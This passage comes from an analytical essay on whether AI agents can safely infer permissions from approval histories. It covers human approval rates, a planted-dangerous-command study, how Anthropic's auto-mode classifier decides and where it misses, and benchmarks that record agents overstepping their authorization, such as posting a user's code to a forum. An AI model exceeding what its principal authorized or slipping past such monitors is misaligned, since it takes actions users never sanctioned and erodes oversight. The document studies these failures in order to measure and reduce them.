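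| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Without any history, the predictor is less accurate than a program that grants every request, which would score 69.3% on these data. But that program would wrongly grant every refused request, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of which is safer.

One to four earlier queries raise accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. Most of this gain comes from a 13-point fall in wrongly withheld permissions, while wrongly granted ones fall by 5 points. An agent that starts acting alone after a handful of answers would therefore have corrected much of its excess caution but would still grant a quarter of the requests its principal would refuse.

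An agent about to act without asking also needs to know how often its predicted approvals are wrong. Participants had refused 12% of the permissions the model granted when it had one to four earlier queries, and 7% when it had the full history. Both error rates are too high for the office assistant, which needed about 97% certainty before sending even a routine reply without asking.

Wu and colleagues can raise the accuracy to 94.4% by using only the model's high-confidence predictions, but these cover just 25.9% of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, the system would decide 259, get about 15 wrong, and leave the other 741 to the person. The overall figures imply that the model's predictions for those 741 would be about 82% accurate.

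The direction of the model's errors depends on the category. In finance, the model wrongly withheld 28% of the permissions participants had granted, and 87.5% of those for payment details. Its highest rate of wrongly granted permissions, 23%, was in the social category, which included text messages and dating apps. A developer who looked only at finance would think the model too cautious and might lower its confidence threshold for every category.

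One participant usually agreed to share data about travel, health and the smart home, but refused for finance, shopping and social matters. The model predicted more approvals in the second group when the history contained more decisions from the first, and more refusals in the first group when the history contained more from the second. Its accuracy for this participant was 49%. The imbalance arose by chance from how the researchers divided the questions, but an agent that proposes only acts it expects the principal to approve would create the same imbalance in every record.

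### Borrowing other people's decisions

If one person's record contains nothing about an act, other people's answers to similar requests may help predict that person's decision. In the Android phone study, a classifier trained only on the other 130 participants had a median accuracy of 66.6%. It reached 86% for people who nearly always give the same answer, but only 56% for those who consider the circumstances.

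Wu and colleagues used *collaborative filtering*, the method by which a film service recommends what viewers with similar tastes enjoyed. It was 83.3% accurate by itself. Adding its most confident recommendations to the language model raised accuracy only from 84.4% to 85.1%, but reduced the share of refused permissions that the model wrongly granted from 17.9% to 15.2%. Adding the less confident recommendations too made the combined model worse. The combined model also tended to follow recommendations even when they were wrong.

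Other people's answers help most with requests that nearly everyone treats alike. With each "yes" counted as 1 and each "no" as 0, the standard deviation measures how evenly people were split. It was 0.125 for music listening history, where about 98% of participants gave the same answer, and 0.498 for account credentials, where they split roughly 55 to 45. Predicting the majority's choice for account credentials would therefore be wrong for almost half of participants.

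The survey by Salerno and colleagues shows a similar pattern for coding agents. About 98% of practitioners were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, but opinions differed about sensitive data, which 62% would never let an agent access. An agent that applied this majority refusal to everyone would ask some of the other 38% for permission unnecessarily. Applying a majority approval to everyone is less safe, because the agent would overreach with everyone who disagrees.

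Self-selected records make it harder to find similar people. Managers A and B approved the same 300 proposals, so collaborative filtering would treat them as a perfect match. If Manager A later approved a deletion, the system might conclude that Manager B would too, although she would refuse every deletion. More approvals of routine replies would only make the match look stronger.

Suppose 100 managers have identical records of approved replies, and 60 of them also allow deletions. The next manager with such a record has about a 60% chance of allowing them too. That is high enough to make it worth asking whether deletions are allowed, but well below the 83% the assistant needs even to move files to a recoverable trash folder.

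The researchers in both studies could use other participants' answers because those participants had been asked about the relevant requests. But if every manager's assistant runs on the same model and avoids proposing deletions, combining their records adds thousands of replies, none of them about deletions.

### Rules from access logs

*Policy mining* uses logs of past access requests to derive rules for which employees can use which files and systems. Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin (2018), in *Mining ABAC Rules from Sparse Logs*, developed a method for logs that contain less than a tenth of all possible requests. ABAC is attribute-based access control, in which rules refer to attributes such as a person's job or country. Cotrini Jimenez (2019), in *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining*, explains the method in detail.

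These access logs have the same bias as an agent's approval record. People mostly request access they expect to have, so the existing policy granted more than 95% of the requests in the three real logs that Cotrini Jimenez describes. Most of the refused requests were mistakes rather than malicious, so the logs contain few of the requests an intruder would make.

In the thesis's example, 48 employees could request access to one resource. The table shows the groups that matter.

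| Group | Employees | Requested and got access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French engineers | 4 | 4 |
| French managers | 4 | 4 |
| French secretaries | 4 | 4 |
| French technicians | 4 | 0 |
| US engineers | 8 | 4 |

None of the French technicians has made a request. Rule-mining programs commonly score a rule by its *confidence*, which is the number of approved requests it covers divided by all the possible requests it covers. "Everyone in France" has a confidence of 12/16, or 75%, and "all engineers" has 8/12, or 67%. A program that relies on this score ranks the rule about France higher, even though that rule would give four technicians access without any evidence that they should have it.

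The remedy is a measure called *reliability*, which scores a rule by its weakest part. Let *r* be a rule, and let *r* ∧ *s* be the same rule with an extra condition *s*, such as "and is a technician". Then

reliability(*r*) = the lowest confidence of *r* ∧ *s*, over all conditions *s* for which *r* ∧ *s* still covers at least *T* possible requests.

The minimum size *T* keeps a good rule from being rejected because one or two requests are missing. With *T* = 4, the rule about France has a reliability of 0 because of the technicians, and the rule about engineers has a reliability of 50% because of the US engineers. The mining program, Rhapsody, keeps rules that cover no refused request and whose reliability reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 30%, it accepts the rule for all engineers and rejects the rule for everyone in France, but it can still accept narrower rules for the French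 managers and secretaries.

Cotrini Jimenez found that a good threshold is close to the share of all possible requests that the log shows as approved, and that a good *T* is around 1% of all possible requests. For the office assistant's 300 approvals on 1,000 occasions, this gives a threshold of 30% and a *T* of 10. Rhapsody would reject the rule "any reply". The rule's confidence is 298/700, or 43%, which is above the threshold, but only 18 of the 100 client replies have an approval, so its reliability is at most 18%. Rhapsody would accept "replies to colleagues", which has 280 approvals on 600 occasions.

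That rule permits 320 replies the manager has never seen. Reliability guards against groups that are missing from the record only if an attribute identifies them. Suppose there are at least ten possible replies about salaries, and the assistant has never proposed any of them. If the record includes each reply's topic, their confidence of 0 would disqualify the rule. If it doesn't, the rule permits the salary replies along with the rest. Reliability is therefore less strict than conservative generalization.

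The measure also counts the absence of requests as evidence against a rule, so it treats a group of acts that were never proposed much like a group of acts that were refused. Cotrini Jimenez accepts this because employees who need access will complain, and groups that never request it will rarely be inconvenienced. The argument is weaker for an agent, which may avoid a common act such as deletion and won't complain that it lacks permission. However, the resulting mistakes are mostly needless questions from the agent.

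The usual test, which learns rules from part of the log and checks them against the rest, doesn't catch rules that grant too much. Suppose nine of the twelve French approvals are used for training and three for testing. The rule "everyone in France" correctly grants all three, because no technician appears in either part. Cotrini Jimenez proposes *universal cross-validation*, which also counts grants outside the log. The rule about France makes seven grants outside the training data, and only three match approvals in the test data, so its precision is 43%. The three narrower rules for French engineers, managers and secretaries make only those three grants outside the training data, so their precision is 100%.

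The experiments used two Amazon logs, a log from a university computer lab and five invented organisations. In the invented organisations, the policy barred everyone with one attribute. When an older program that relied on confidence was made strict enough to wrongly grant fewer than 5% of the requests that should have been refused, it allowed fewer than 40% of the legitimate test requests, while Rhapsody allowed nearly all of them.

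Organisations can avoid some of these risks by using a log only to narrow permissions that people have already granted. *Automatically reducing privilege for access control policies* describes a program that does this for access policies in Amazon's cloud service. The program looks for the least permissive readable policy that still allows every observed request. If the log is unrepresentative, the program may remove a permission that someone needs, but it can never allow more than the old policy did. An office assistant could use its record in the same way if its manager first set a broad limit.

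### Testing on acts the agent avoided

None of these studies tests predictions about acts that an agent avoided proposing. Wijesekera and colleagues tested their classifier on prompts that the phone had sampled in the same way as the training prompts. Wu and colleagues held back some scenarios, but researchers had chosen those too. Universal cross-validation does include requests that nobody made, but it counts granting any of them as a mistake, without checking whether the organisation would have approved. In the thesis's example, US secretaries should have access although none has requested it, and Cotrini Jimenez argues that a program should still lose marks for granting it without evidence. This sensibly discourages guessing, but it doesn't measure how often the guesses would be wrong.

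To measure overreach, a researcher could let an agent choose its own proposals for a few weeks and train a predictor on the principal's answers. The researcher would then randomly sample acts that the agent had avoided but the predictor would permit, and ask the principal about each. The share refused would be a direct estimate of how often the predictor is wrong to permit such acts.

Wu and colleagues have released their data, so a first test needs no new participants. A researcher could train the predictor only on requests that most people accept, such as those for entertainment and calendar data, and then count how many finance requests it grants that participants had refused.

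## Approvals and overreach in AI agents in use and under test

Most of the calculations so far assume that the principal reads each proposal before answering it. Several studies from 2026 measured how often people approve things they should refuse, which affects how much an agent can learn from an approval.

### Approval rates in Claude Code

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, which cover its own coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the agent's permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the rate at 97% and reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

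Refusals of permission prompts therefore fell from 7% to 3% between the two posts. Claude Code may have become better at proposing what users want, or users may have become quicker to approve. Saved rules make the change harder to interpret. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Such rules mostly remove prompts that users would have approved anyway, which should make refusals more common among the remaining prompts.

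The 97% mixes two things, the share of prompts that ask for permitted acts and the share of forbidden acts that users approve anyway. Let *f* be the share of prompts that ask for forbidden acts, and *a* the chance that a user approves a forbidden act. If users approve every permitted act, the refusal rate is *f*(1 − *a*), so

*f* = 0.03 / (1 − *a*).

A 97% approval rate is consistent with very different rates of forbidden requests. If users always notice and reject forbidden acts, 3% of prompts ask for one. If they approve 86.4% of forbidden acts, 22% of prompts do, and if they approve 95%, 60% do. These figures aren't estimates of how often Claude Code asks for something forbidden. Anthropic thinks most prompts are for safe, routine commands, which is plausible. But the approval rate alone isn't enough to distinguish a well-behaved agent from an inattentive user.

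The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users don't approve everything by habit. By the measure used earlier for Android prompts, an answer about a plan carries 0.96 bits on average, and an answer to a permission prompt carries 0.19. But rejecting a plan may not mean the same thing as refusing a permission, because the user may only want the work done another way, without forbidding any action in the plan.

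### The planted command

Anthropic also measured inattention directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

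Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an automatic reviewer that can take the user's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

Testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Adding a human check to auto mode would therefore have raised the number of commands blocked only from 937 to 943.

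The 13.6% figure may not hold in ordinary use. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Developers might read more carefully when a production database is at stake, or less carefully after months of routine prompts. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and people would probably miss subtler overreach more often. The drop after 50 prompts could partly reflect which testers got that far. Anthropic published the study in the post that announced auto mode as the default, so it had an interest in the comparison.

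### What one approval is worth

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the principal forbids an act. It asks, and the principal approves. If principals approve 86.4% of forbidden acts and every permitted one, the chance that the act is forbidden is now

(0.05 × 0.864) / (0.05 × 0.864 + 0.95) ≈ 4.3%.

The approval has reduced the agent's suspicion by less than a seventh. Ten independent approvals of the same kind of act would reduce it to about 1.2%, because the factor 0.864 would apply ten times. The table shows the same calculation with the rates from early and late in a session.

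| When the principal answers | Forbidden acts approved | Suspicion after one approval | After ten independent approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in a session | 83% | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| Average over all testers | 86.4% | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| After 50 or more prompts | 95% | 4.8% | 3.1% |

The office assistant can accept a suspicion of about 3% that a routine reply is forbidden, a level it would reach after four independent approvals at the average rate. For permanently deleting a client folder, it can accept only 0.014%, which would take 41 such approvals. This is far fewer than the 21,600 required by the zero-refusal bound, because this calculation assumes that such deletions are either all permitted or all forbidden.

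However, the approvals are unlikely to be independent. Someone who approved the first prompt without reading it will probably treat the second the same way. In the extreme case, 86.4% of principals approve everything and the other 13.6% catch every forbidden act. Ten or even 300 approvals from one principal are then no more evidence than one. The suspicion stays at 4.3%, so the assistant never becomes certain enough even to send a routine reply without asking. The true figure is presumably between 1.2% and 4.3%, but the study can't show where, because each tester saw only one planted command.

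An approval is stronger evidence that a request is safe when the prompt gives the approver better information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants with a conventional prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55%) and 91.7% of legitimate ones. At these rates, if a request has a 5% chance of being unsafe, an approval lowers that chance to 3.1%. A refusal raises it to only 22%, because participants sometimes refused legitimate requests too.

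With a prompt designed around the consequences of the request, participants approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests and 85.8% of legitimate ones. One approval with this prompt lowers the suspicion to 1.5%, nearly as much as ten independent approvals at the testers' average rate. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. With a plain chronological log of the same facts, they approved 39 unsafe requests, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer who wants to learn from approvals should therefore store what the principal saw along with the answer.

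### How auto mode reads authorization

Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that they can neither inspect nor control. Auto mode is a reviewer of this kind, although Anthropic has published an unusually full account of how it decides.

Read-only actions, edits to files inside the project and actions covered by a narrow saved rule skip review. A classifier, itself a language model, checks everything else, including most shell commands and web requests.

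The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance if the agent claimed that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. The classifier is instructed to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize the agent to delete a batch of them.

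Anthropic's auto mode also sets aside saved rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that allows any Python command. The user explicitly approved these rules, but many people create them for convenience while answering prompts by hand.

The classifier first applies a quick filter that leans toward blocking, then reasons at more length about whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic used 10,000 tool calls by its own employees to measure how often the classifier blocked actions needlessly, and 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized to measure how often it missed dangerous ones.

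| | Harmless acts blocked | Overeager acts missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage thus prevents about 81 needless blocks per 1,000 harmless actions, but lets through another 10% or so of the overeager ones. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, the second stage is worthwhile as long as each overeager action it lets through does less damage than about 780 needless blocks. It is easy to accept that a stray edit meets this condition, but not that a deleted production database does.

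Anthropic's explanation of the 17% is that, in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. In some, the user had asked for something related, such as cleaning up a pull request, but hadn't mentioned the forced overwrite the agent attempted. In others, the user had approved a similar act earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

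This evidence comes from very few cases. A 17% miss rate on 52 acts means about nine misses, and with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of misses that involved an earlier approval, but it can be no more than about nine.

Anthropic's 52 acts come from sessions in which an employee denied the act or someone flagged it afterward, so the sample leaves out any overeager act that an employee approved without reading the prompt and nobody noticed later. The planted-command study suggests that the classifier also misses such acts more often. Auto mode missed 6 of the 143 commands that testers blocked (4%), but 110 of the 910 that they approved (12%). If real overeager acts follow the same pattern, the 17% figure is too low.

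The August post doesn't update the 17% figure, and its newer results measure other things. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After improvements to the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately malicious, so these rates are a poor guide to how the classifier handles an honest agent that reads too much into an earlier approval.

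Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful act that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work. The flagged sessions are also a selected sample, and the percentages apply only to them.

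When the classifier lets an act through under automatic review, the principal hasn't decided anything. If the system logs that act as approved, an agent that learns from its record will count the classifier's mistakes as the principal's wishes. When auto mode asks the user, usually after blocking something, the answers concern only doubtful acts. A developer therefore has to record whether the principal or the classifier made each decision.

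### Approvals under standing rules

Yan tested whether rules that users write in advance avoid the problem of inattentive answers. The 113 participants had no professional software background, and each supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned tasks. One group approved or refused every action. A second answered only when a model escalated an action to them. The third first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

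The group that wrote rules blocked the fewest excess actions, 40%, compared with 60% for the group that answered every prompt and 54% for the group with model review. Only the difference between the rule-writing group and the group that answered every prompt remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Of the 140 rules participants wrote, 114 were "ask" rules, which left the decision for later. The agent carried out 148 excess actions in this group. Participants had approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. The table shows how often people approved some of these actions when prompted.

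| Action beyond the task | Asked about everything | Asked after model review | Asked under their own rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone the airport | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column leaves out people who had chosen "never", but the absence of these strictest people can explain at most part of its high approval rate. Even if participants would have refused all 46 excess actions that their rules decided automatically, they would have approved 133 out of 245, or 54%, still more than 40%. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, but the difference in blocking was slightly larger among the original participants. The experiment doesn't show why people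 who had written "ask" were then more willing to approve.

Some of these approvals were surely sincere, since a traveler may be glad that the agent phoned the airport. Others are harder to interpret as real permission. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they wanted the agent to handle specific examples. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" for an excess action but their rule later sent it to an approval prompt. They approved it in 24 of them. They may have changed their minds once they saw the action in context or clicked without remembering their earlier answer, and an agent that saw only the approval couldn't tell which.

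Yan's first group refused 60% of the excess actions, while Anthropic's testers blocked 14% of dangerous commands. The tasks differed in many ways, including how often there was something to refuse, which depends on what the agent chooses to propose. Yan's participants had something to refuse in 7 of 18 prompts, whereas the testers had one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. People may pay less attention when there is rarely anything to catch, though neither study tested this. If so, an agent that proposes only safe acts collects uninformative approvals and also makes its principal less likely to notice a proposal that should be refused.

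Participants felt equally in control under all three designs. The whole session was simulated and took about 11 minutes, so it can't show what people would do after months of prompts about their own money and messages.

### Benchmarks of overreach

An agent may also act without asking for approval. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and expands them into AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 test tasks. In one, the user asks for help with a compilation error and allows the agent to consult a forum, but the agent posts the user's code there from the user's account.

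Each task was run with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in all. Agents went beyond their authorization in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents overstepped about as often when the act caused direct harm as when it didn't, which suggests that training them to avoid harm doesn't teach them to stay within their instructions.

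Every task is based on a known failure and includes some pressure or temptation to repeat it, so the 19.2% isn't the rate for ordinary use. The score also counts only the excess acts defined for each task, so it misses any others.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Agents that asked overstepped less often with every model and agent program, but this is only an association. The statistical adjustment covered model, agent program, reasoning effort and domain, but not the individual task, and some tasks may make an agent both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep. The simulated user also refused every forbidden proposal, so these agents never received a careless approval. Asking would offer much less protection with a principal like Anthropic's testers.

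*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Authorization Drift Benchmark, which has 648 tasks. Each task has a permitted route that takes some effort and a tempting shortcut that breaks the rules. For example, when the task is to draft a follow-up email, the agent has the contact details it needs but can also search a manager's mailbox for more background.

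The most capable models among the 13 crossed a boundary in 43% to 61% of runs. The most common violation was collecting more data than the task allowed, usually early on. In about 86% of the tasks analyzed, at least one run succeeded without a violation, so most tasks didn't force the agent to overstep. The models with the lowest violation rates often failed to do the work. The model with the lowest rate, 3%, completed only 27% of its tasks.

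Cao and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test rather than an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. They accepted a task only if the models took a shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs by two models. One of those models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest rate of all, 61%, possibly in part because its own trial runs helped determine which tasks were accepted.

An agent that infers overly broad permissions might in principle never use the extra ones. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *OVERACT*. They gave seven models requests such as "check my balance" and counted the tools each model called beyond those the wording strictly required. Without a permission list, the models called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as necessary.

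A list that permitted exactly the necessary tools removed nearly all excess calls without reducing necessary ones. Adding extra tools to the list increased excess calls roughly in proportion. If this holds for inferred permissions, an assistant that wrongly concludes it may delete files is likely to delete some.

OverAct counts anything beyond the literal request as excess, which is stricter than most users would be. People who reviewed 340 of the excess calls judged 71% unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% wanted. The unwanted share was 93% for precise requests and 64% for vague ones. By the definition of the permitted set, at least the wanted calls were not overreach.

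The same experiments support Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from its classifier. Models' excess calls reached about 9% more personal data when the models had to justify each planned call before making it. That amount fell by more than a third when they had to remove calls they couldn't justify, without first writing out reasons.

### Does a history of approvals change what an agent does?

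None of these benchmarks varies the agent's history of approvals. AuthorizationBench comes closest, because some of its tasks include an outdated instruction that still looks relevant, or information left over from another session, but each run is limited to five minutes. The Authorization Drift Benchmark stays within one session, and OverAct starts each request afresh.

Three other experiments from 2026 do change the history. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided whether to approve a new case under a written policy after seeing three past cases. The researchers changed both the facts of the past cases and their recorded answers. Without past cases, the model approved 55.1% of the new ones. With them, it approved the following shares.

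| Recorded answers to the past cases | Facts favored approval | Facts favored denial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| Not shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| All denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing only the recorded answers from denied to approved raised approval of the new case by about 42 percentage points on average. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, shifted by about 33 points. Compared with no recorded answers, three denials lowered the approval rate by 28 to 31 points, while three approvals raised it by 11 to 14. A system that discards denials would therefore remove the answers that affected this model most.

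The left-hand column resembles the record of an agent that proposes only safe acts. Three clear cases with approvals made the model stricter than it was with no past cases, perhaps because the new case looked weaker beside them. The right-hand column resembles a record that contains careless approvals, and it made the model much more lenient. A few approvals that the principal gave without reading might therefore widen an agent's boundary more than hundreds of routine ones. However, the model was judging other people's cases, and it had only three precedents.

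*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) studies a small model on the user's device that decides whether to release files to a larger model in the cloud. After correctly releasing a file that resembled a restricted one, the small model often released the restricted file too. In the most affected model, a single such precedent roughly halved the share of episodes without a violation. When the earlier release was of an ordinary file, the same model correctly asked the user about the restricted one. Stating the status of each file removed most of the effect, so the model seems to have generalized from a resemblance that had nothing to do with why the first release was allowed. However, the precedent was the model's own decision rather than a principal's approval.

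*When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) varies how many harmless tasks an agent has completed and checks whether the permissions stored during those tasks also cover a later harmful act. It tests what stored permissions cover, not what an agent infers from a pattern of answers to its proposals.

No published experiment appears to vary the record an agent sees of its principal's answers to its own proposals and count how often the agent then oversteps without asking. Whether 300 approvals make an agent more likely to delete a folder unasked is therefore unknown. An experiment would have to test routine and careless approvals separately, because precedents resembling each shifted DeepSeek's decisions in opposite directions.
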